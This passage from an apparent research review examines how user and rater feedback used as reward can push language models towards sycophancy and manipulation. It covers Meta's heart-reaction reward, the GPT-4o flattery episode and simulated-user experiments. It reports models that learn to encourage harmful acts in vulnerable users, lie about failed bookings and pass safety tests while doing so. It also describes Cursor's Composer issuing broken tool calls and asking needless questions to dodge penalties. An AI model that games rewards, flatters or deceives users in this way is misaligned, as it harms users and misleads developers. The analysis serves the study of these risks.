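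These results are all derived mathematically. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no rater data, and they call their values for $f$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ illustrative. The formulas also assume an exact fit for one pair and a fully optimised policy.

The paper's hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain from disturbing material, high workloads and poor support may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation, and the paper acknowledges that there is little from preference ranking. Because the trained model isn't the cause of this change in raters, the resulting bias would enter the reward signal from outside, without a feedback loop. The arithmetic applies whatever causes the bias, but a loop requires $f$ or $\delta$ to depend on what the model wrote in earlier batches, and the paper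 doesn't model that dependence.

### What the proposed audit could detect

The audit checks finished models for signs of the hypothesised bias. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects, and the border between emotional support and safety refusal. Auditors sample at least five responses per prompt from each model and measure features such as how early validation begins and how much there is relative to practical advice. If strained raters shaped the reward, the validating style should appear mainly on the distressing prompts, whereas general training towards warmth should increase it on all prompts.

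Such a pattern could have other causes, including a deliberate choice by the developer. The planned pilot would test only whether the measurements work. It would compare three checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose DPO preference labels came from GPT-4o. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that a direct test needs developers' private records of what each rater saw and chose.

With those records, they would look for drift that remains after controlling for prompt topic, instructions and model version. That makes sense for studying strain, but if each new version changes the raters who read its outputs, controlling for version could hide the model's own influence. A comparison group of raters who read only an older model's outputs would avoid this problem.

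Ordinary quality checks may not reveal a shift, because a reward model tested on labels from the same changed raters will appear to predict people well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted preference labels and found that between a sixth and a third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, while the standard accuracy measure barely changed. This is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, although a weaker signal isn't the same as one tilted towards a style.

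### Evidence that people's judgements change

No published study appears to have measured the whole route, in which a batch of a model's outputs lastingly changes contracted raters and their labels then retrain the model. Parts of it have been studied in people other than contracted raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that people can be taught to label differently. After they were trained to judge behaviour in a grid world by a particular standard, their preference labels moved towards it. The researchers taught that standard deliberately, whereas a model's outputs would have to do so as a side effect.

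The largest study of evaluators over time is by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed about 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, all comparing models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from May 2023 to August 2024. It rose by 1.90 points a month among voters followed for at least a month, so the change wasn't just a matter of different people turning up. (The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.)

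Preferences between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is somewhat reassuring for RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons. Mixing absolute scores from different months would still make older answers look better than they should. The flat trend also doesn't rule out that raters increasingly liked a style that strong and weak models share.

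Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher verdicts to standards that rise as AI improves. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so at least some of the change probably came from experience elsewhere. Seeing a stronger model in the previous comparison didn't make the next verdict harsher. This is a fairly weak link in a single developer's feedback loop, because the developer's own model is only part of the market that changes the evaluators.

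*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to isolating the effect of a model's style. About 2,000 UK adults each talked to one version of Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. Some versions acted like a warm companion and others were cold and formal. On a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, the warm versions led by 11 points at the start and by 4 points at the twentieth session. People tired of the warm style and grew to like the formal one. Helpfulness ratings showed no such pattern.

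This is carried-over influence, and it works against the style people liked at first. In the formula above, $\delta$ would be negative for warmth, and retraining on returning raters' labels would make the policy less warm. However, the participants rated their own conversations and never chose between a warm reply and a formal one.

An AI's answers can also shift people's own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then showed them an AI's answer. The AI said "more sad" about 65% of the time, although that was correct only half the time. Before the AI was introduced, people answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last block of trials, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad", though they gave these before seeing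 the AI's answer for that group. The shift was smaller when the researchers described the AI as another person. In a different task, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgements.

These participants applied what they had learned to new examples, as the rater loop requires. But they learned from explicit verdicts about faces, whereas a rater usually reads answers without being told which is better. The effect of exposure also doesn't always grow with repetition. In an exploratory analysis, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that each further exposure to AI-generated faces, compared with real ones, made no detectable difference to later ratings of hireability or trustworthiness.

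### Telling a changed rater from an inconsistent one

Raters also change their minds for no obvious reason. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether passages were annoying to read, and on hidden repeats they kept 61 and 67 of 80 labels. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers still rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, so a jump between batches may not be due to a model's influence.

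*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available. If so, raters may be easy to sway in the moment but have no settled taste for a model to change.

With this much noise, a study would need roughly 4,400 independent judgements from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of telling a preference of 0.53 from one of 0.50. It would need more if raters who work together change together.

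### Raters who consult a language model

A rater may also paste two answers into an assistant and ask which is better. This can link one batch to the next even if the rater hasn't changed, because the assistant may have. If the assistant is a released version of the model in training, that model influences the labels it is trained on.

Crowd workers do use language models for writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used one for a summarisation task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at around 30% on a similar task, and found that asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut use by about half. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026)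 cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. None of these figures covers preference labelling, where a language model would save less work because clicking a button is already easy.

When annotators see a model's suggestion, they tend to take it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label themes in conversations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions moved the workers' labels towards the model's but didn't make them faster. The models then appeared to perform better when measured against these labels. Each worker took part in only one condition, so the experiment can't show whether anyone kept judging like the model after the suggestions stopped. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes the simple precaution of showing the model's label only after the annotator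 has recorded her own.

### Turnover, pool size and contracts

Turnover lowers $f$. If returning raters supply 15% of the labels instead of 60%, and the model has still changed a third of them, $f$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a warm answer then rise by a factor of about 1.35 instead of 3.3. $f$ depends on returning raters' share of the labels, which can be large even when few raters return. In Chen and colleagues' data, the 6% of voters observed over at least a month cast 29% of the votes. Comparable figures for contracted pools don't seem to be public.

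Having several raters judge each pair reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but not of a change the raters share. If three raters vote independently and each prefers the warm answer with probability 0.53, the majority prefers it with probability about 0.545, so the vote slightly enlarges the shift. Checks on agreement between raters also miss a shared change. Clear guidelines should help more, because they give returning raters a reference outside their own recent experience, at least until somebody revises them.

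The route should be strongest with a small pool of experts on long contracts. One expert in a pool of ten supplies about a tenth of the labels, and she reads responses from the same family of models for months. Her knowledge may protect her from false claims in her field, but perhaps not from coming to prefer a certain kind of explanation. Daily use of the assistant outside work adds to her exposure. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a 28-day study, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that personal conversations with an AI moved people's preferences towards it.

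### Whether the loop closes through returning raters

The model's outputs reach the raters, whose job is to read them. It is less certain that any resulting change in the raters lasts until the next batch. Experiments with other people make this plausible, but nobody has shown it in contracted raters, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that some changes would work against the style that caused them. Changes to the written instructions do last. If the same raters return, or the next raters follow the revised instructions, their labels train the model or its successor.

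As with the retrained reward model, standard training gives a response no credit for its effect on later labels, so any incentive to shape raters' preferences stays hidden from the policy. The policy could still drift towards whatever the raters have come to like.

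## Production user ratings used as reward

Users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions and may come back with more, whereas contracted raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. At least two large developers have used these user ratings as a reward signal. Meta described its method in a research paper, and OpenAI described its own after an update to ChatGPT went wrong.

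### How users differ from contracted raters

Users know what they wanted from an answer, while contractors have to guess. But users also have a stake in what the answer says. If a user asks who was right in a quarrel with his sister, an answer can please him just by taking his side, while a contractor has no reason to care whose side it takes. Users may also be worse than contractors at spotting mistakes, since people often ask questions because they don't know the answer.

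The model also has more information about a user than about a contractor. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. The exception is an annotator who chats with the model before rating it. A user's messages reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the answer. Some products also have a memory feature that carries details from earlier conversations into later ones, so the model may have months of notes about the user.

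Users choose whether to rate, and few do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, receive a Love reaction, a heart that users add by holding down on a message. With ratings this scarce, a small group of enthusiasts can supply a large share of them. If 2% of users react ten times as often as everyone else, they give about 17% of the reactions.

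Unlike contractors, who have to finish their batch, users who are displeased with a model can leave. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day thumbs-down share was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but such departures could produce the kind of population shift that Krueger and colleagues described.

Finally, a thumbs-up applies to a single response. A contractor compares responses to the same prompt, whereas thumbs ratings come from different people on different occasions. A reward model trained on these ratings can therefore learn to score features of the occasion as if they were features of a good answer.

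### Meta's reward model for Love reactions

Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction partly because it predicted whether users stayed. A 10-percentage-point higher share of Love reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

They then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to estimate the probability that a message would receive a heart. It read up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's response. Write $p$ for its estimate and $s$ for the label, which is 1 if the user added a heart and 0 if not. The loss for one message is

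$$-\big[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Han and colleagues oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the million training examples. They labeled every other message 0, whether the user had disliked it or just hadn't reacted. Even users who never rate anything therefore act as evaluators, because not reacting to a response counts against it.

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt it wrote four candidate responses, and training used the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues kept the weights on these at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions with different weights on P[Love]. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

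| Weight on P[Love] | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on some users' reactions increased reactions from users in general. The increase is small in absolute terms, because a 28% gain on a 0.1% base rate is 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller gain is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can write many.

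The responses became more cheerful without becoming longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The policy wrote "bye" more often because the reward model had picked up on when users give hearts. Users tend to add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. P[Love] learned to score farewells highly, and the policy learned to write them. In one case, the policy replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version trained with the largest weight on P[Love] sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

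P[Love] also sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter it.

All of this could happen without any user changing. The farewells came from exploiting an error in a fixed reward model, which also happens with reward models trained on contractors' labels. There is still a closed loop, because users' reactions to the deployed assistant went into the reward for its next version, but Han and colleagues describe only one pass through it. They used the hearts given to the three new versions to compare them, and don't report training another reward model on those hearts.

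### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, after seeing this behaviour, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

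OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen the effects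 of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

An invented example shows how weakening one signal and adding another can work together. Suppose that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while users' thumbs score it 0.5 above. If the developer replaces the primary signal with a mixture of 70% primary and 30% thumbs, the flattering answer's total disadvantage shrinks from 1 to

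$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

The frank answer still scores higher, but the optimal policy now writes the flattering one more often. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and the KL penalty has strength $\beta = 1$, the flattering answer's share rises from 27% to 37%. It would have risen to 33% even if users had been indifferent to flattery, because the primary signal, which penalises flattery, would have had less weight. In this example, diluting the primary signal causes about two-thirds of the increase, and users' liking for flattery causes the rest.

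OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's weights or a comparison run without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can make the same division for that model. The evidence that thumbs data pushed it towards agreement is OpenAI's own hedged judgement. This is still unusually direct evidence from a production system, because OpenAI put users' ratings into the reward and concluded that they probably favoured agreeable answers.

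The episode doesn't show that ChatGPT changed its users and then learned from their changed ratings, because the ratings may have come from people who had always liked being agreed with. The sycophantic version also had little time to shape its successor through new ratings, since OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's remark about interactions evolving over time could fit a change in users, but it doesn't show whether they come to like flattery more or tire of it. OpenAI's posts report no test comparing new and long-standing users' ratings of the same answers. The metrics they describe came from an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. That test helped persuade OpenAI to release the update.

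### Answers that people prefer and that change them

An assistant could earn more reward by changing its users if the answers that change them also get good ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which sycophantic answers both changed users and got good ratings.

In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to either a sycophantic version of the model, instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, or a version instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. On seven-point scales, those who had talked to the sycophantic version afterwards rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise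 repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its responses about 0.5 points higher, trusted it more, and rated themselves about 0.6 points more likely to use it again for similar questions.

In a companion experiment, 804 people read a dilemma and one AI response while imagining they were the person asking. The same pattern appeared, with larger differences in how right they felt (2.1 points) and in their willingness to make repairs (1.3 points).

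The second version in the conversation study was instructed to find the participant at fault, so it wasn't a neutral baseline. Some of the gap between the two versions may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves and dislike the critic, rather than from flattery. A third group with an even-handed assistant would have helped separate these effects.

Cheng and colleagues measured how participants' views of a quarrel changed immediately after a single conversation with a model. A feedback loop through changed users also requires the conversation to change how they rate later answers. Someone who has become surer that she was right may give a higher rating to the next answer that agrees with her. But each participant rated only the version of the model she had talked to, so the experiment can't show whether the conversation changed how she would judge other answers. Nobody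 trained a model on these ratings, either.

If flattered users act on their stronger intention to return, they'll supply a larger share of later ratings, even if their tastes don't change.

Ratings from real users show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had thumbs-up rates above the baseline.

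This finding is observational. People looking for validation may be more likely both to receive it and to rate it highly, so the higher ratings don't prove that the risky content caused them. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the users sending feedback had come to trust AI more, whether different users had begun to send it, or whether something else was responsible.

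The few cases in which people visibly acted on Claude's answers show that a thumbs-up can miss harm. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and most kept believing them and so had no reason to regret a good rating. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it almost at once, but a thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have come before the regret.

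### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams and colleagues had already tried training a model repeatedly on user feedback, with language models playing the users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs without needing pairs. Each round went as follows:

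1. The current policy held a short conversation from each of a set of opening situations, typically 160 per environment.
2. A second language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated the policy's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO made the responses in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated policy then began the next round.

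They did this in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
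| Political-questions | The user asks about politics and reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could get a good rating from them. Since this is unrealistic for therapy, Williams and colleagues also mixed in users who rated such behaviour badly. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

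Having few gameable users offers little protection if the model can distinguish them from other users, as it can in practice. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouraging a harmful habit gains 4 points with them but loses 4 points with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose 3.84 points per user on average, so training would discourage it if the model couldn't distinguish between users. But a model that can do so gains 4 points with each gameable user by encouraging only them, and loses nothing with the others. Having fewer gameable users gives training fewer chances to find this strategy, but doesn't remove the incentive.

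This kind of targeting is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety-training data into each round. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk by much, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. A developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

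The second was to have a GPT-4o-mini judge remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point harm scale and one that trained the model against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch.

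The judge's mistakes don't fully explain these results. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed more of the subtle cases.

The model that plays the simulated users keeps the same weights and instructions between rounds, and each conversation starts from a written situation that includes nothing earlier policies said. So the experiments can test influence within a conversation but not influence that carries over from one conversation to the next. Williams and colleagues called the behaviour "feedback gaming" for much the same reason, as they thought "tampering" suited deeper and more lasting changes to people.

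The action-advice setting comes closest to a changed evaluator. The chatbot's first message affects whether the simulated user goes through with the harmful act. If the user does, they have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training scored a conversation by its average rating over all turns, so the first message received credit for its effect on the later rating. This credit stopped at the end of the conversation, which had only two turns in this setting. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and the models didn't become noticeably more harmful.

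Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their settings were partly artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful acts turned out well. They argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, since the model can learn to target them. This is a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish how common such behaviour would be with real users.

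### A later test with more models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings, leaving out booking-assistance, and trained 11 older open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. Eshuijs et al. measured harm as the difference in harmfulness between a model's answers to gameable users and its answers to other users.

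Larger models did better in therapy-talk and worse in action-advice and political-questions. The rank correlation between a model's size and its largest gap was −0.84 in therapy-talk, +0.81 in action-advice and +0.72 in political-questions. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made action-advice more like therapy-talk in stages. In therapy-talk, the instructions cast the model as a therapist and describe the user's vulnerabilities. In action-advice, the model is a general chatbot and has to infer from a validation-seeking tone which users are gameable. Casting the model as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with model size. The results came close to those for therapy-talk only after the researchers also added the descriptions of vulnerabilities and removed the differences in tone. The larger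 models seem to have been better both at heeding explicit warnings about a user and at noticing and exploiting subtle signs that a user wanted validation.

In therapy-talk, two 7-billion-parameter models without instruction and safety training developed large gaps, while their safety-trained counterparts showed little or no such behaviour, so model size alone didn't provide the protection.

The training algorithm may matter too. Williams and colleagues' method picked the ten best conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, which compared five answers to the same prompt in their setup. If a model almost never writes harmful answers, the five will rarely include one to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that this makes safety training more likely to persist,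 but they didn't compare the two algorithms directly.

Their users were also simulated. In the two advice settings, responses that asked the user a question tended to earn higher simulated satisfaction, but when Meta trained on real users' heart reactions, follow-up questions fell by half. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a heart and a satisfaction score measure different things, but a simulated user is a poor guide to what a particular production signal will reward.

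### Which influence reaches the reward

Training a model on user ratings creates a feedback loop in which the model directly influences its own reward. OpenAI trained on user ratings in April 2025, and Meta did so for the versions it tested.

It is less clear how widely developers do this now. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and revising how it collects and uses feedback. It said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which changes the user signal but still relies on it. Han and colleagues listed retention and trust among the signals Meta might explore next. It is unclear from Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 whether ratings serve as a reward. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in training assistants, but they don't separate users' feedback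 from contractors'.

Carried-over influence has more opportunity to build up in users than in contractors, because users may talk to the same assistant for months about things they care about. The direction of that influence is uncertain, since people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial tired of the warm assistant. None of the production cases or experiments above traces a change in users through their later ratings to a successor model.

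Training rewards direct influence, and it can reward flattering one user and being frank with another. If the developer scores whole conversations, an early message can get credit for making the user more receptive to a later one, as in action-advice. Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't give a message credit for effects beyond the conversation.

A label based on retention or long-term satisfaction could credit an answer for its effects on later conversations. The label would then reward an answer for making the user want to return, whether because the answer was useful or because it left the user more dependent on the assistant.

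## Training on live use and choosing releases by user metrics

A developer can reward a model's long-term effects on users without training on a label that measures them. It can test several candidate models on separate groups of users for a few weeks, then release the one whose users come back most. This widens the feedback loop to include everything a candidate did during the test that affected whether its users came back. A developer can also shorten the loop by training on live use, so that a user's reaction changes the model within hours.

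### A completion model retrained every two hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI feature, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company turns programmers' acceptances and rejections into a reward.

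In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

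Training follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\; a\sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's suggestion or silence, and $R$ is the reward. The formula requires suggestions from the current policy, so each update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Cursor therefore sends each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next update. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

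The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Assuming users used the editor as often as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Nearly all the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which is what the reward was meant to encourage.

The formula treats the distribution of states, $P$, as independent of the policy. In real use, an accepted suggestion changes the code and may change the programmer's habits, but the formula doesn't credit the suggestion for either effect. It describes a one-step learner, although the part of the reward that covers further suggestions may extend the credit over a short run of edits.

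RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop, also without a separate reward model. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 15 seconds checking a long suggestion counts as having rejected it, so the reward favors suggestions that people accept quickly.

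### How the Composer agent avoided bad scores

Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

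In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, live training of Composer 1.5 produced modest gains. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

Cursor also found Composer exploiting the reward in two ways. In the first, Composer learned to issue broken tool calls (the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program) on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call avoids the penalty by removing the example from training. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

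In the second, Composer began asking more clarifying questions and making fewer edits. Part of the reward was based on its edits, so asking a question instead of making a risky edit avoided the penalty for bad code. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They say the editing rate would otherwise have fallen steeply.

Both exploits depended on the score for doing nothing. Tab's simplified reward gives silence a score of zero, which correctly trains the model to withhold poor suggestions. But in Composer, the model could get out of difficult work by avoiding judgement.

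Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but also makes exploits harder to hide, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. This is a good argument about broken commands and unnecessary questions, but a much weaker one about exploits that users enjoy, such as flattery. It is weaker still if the model has changed what users enjoy.

Live training is only one part of how Cursor makes these models. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor trains its coding models mainly in simulated environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the newer model's improvement to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor hasn't said how much of either model's behaviour comes from live rewards.

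### The same users judge each new version

With an update every 1.5 to 2 hours, a programmer who works an eight-hour day could use four or five versions of Tab. With Composer's five-hour cycle, she could use two versions of the agent. Most of the people who judged a morning checkpoint are still working that afternoon, whereas a pool of contracted raters may turn over between batches of labels.

A short interval between updates therefore makes it much easier for carried-over influence to reach the reward. When updates are two hours apart, even a brief change in a user can affect the next model's training, whereas with months between updates the change would have to last for months. If a run of good suggestions leads a programmer to stop reading them carefully, her next acceptances will train the next checkpoint, even if she is careful again the next day.

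But each checkpoint has little time to change users. Any substantial change would have to build up over many versions, and a developer that compares each checkpoint only with the one before might miss it. Cursor's posts don't report whether long-standing and new users accept different suggestions, so there is no direct evidence of such a change.

Suggestions a programmer has already accepted can also influence which later ones are accepted, because they become part of the code. If a programmer accepts a certain way of naming variables, later suggestions that follow it will fit the file better and are more likely to be accepted. The model has changed the code it works with without changing the programmer's standards. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, this path runs through the state of the world rather than the reward function.

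Cursor's offline tests may involve a similar path. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Naman Jain, 2026) says the company builds its main test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. Cursor traces committed code (code that a programmer has saved to the project) back to the request that led an agent to produce it, then uses that code as the reference solution. The agent's earlier work can thus become part of the standard that later checkpoints must meet. This influence may be slight, because the engineers had to accept the code first and the graders allow for more than one correct approach.

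### Accepted code and approved advice

Accepting code differs from approving of advice because code has to work. If a program crashes, fails a test or annoys the next person who edits it, the programmer has a reason to remove it, whereas someone who gets flattering advice about a quarrel has no test to run.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that use this difference. The first, Cursor's "Keep Rate", is the share of an agent's code that remains in the project after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model checks users' replies for signs of satisfaction. Moving on to the next feature suggests that the agent succeeded, while pasting in an error report suggests that it failed. Heule and Katz use these measures to compare versions of the harness, the instructions and software around the model, and don't describe them as rewards. But the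 persistence of edits, which Cursor reported for Composer when it was trained on live use, is much like Keep Rate.

A model can still influence these measures. In Wen and colleagues' study, the students judging programs approved more wrong ones after the model was trained, because the programs passed the few tests the students wrote. In ordinary work, code may remain in a project because nobody has checked it. If an agent's fluent explanations lead a programmer to review less, its Keep Rate can rise while its code gets worse. Measuring after a longer interval gives faults more time to appear, but the agent also has more time to change how the programmer reviews.

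Jackson and colleagues expect this trade-off to become more important. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they think future agents will work alone for several hours before the user judges the finished result. Feedback would then be rarer, and each judgement would cover more of the agent's actions.

### How a test selects what training ignored

Cursor, OpenAI and many other companies use A/B tests to compare versions of a product. Each group of users stays with one version, so if that version changes its users, their later behaviour counts for or against it.

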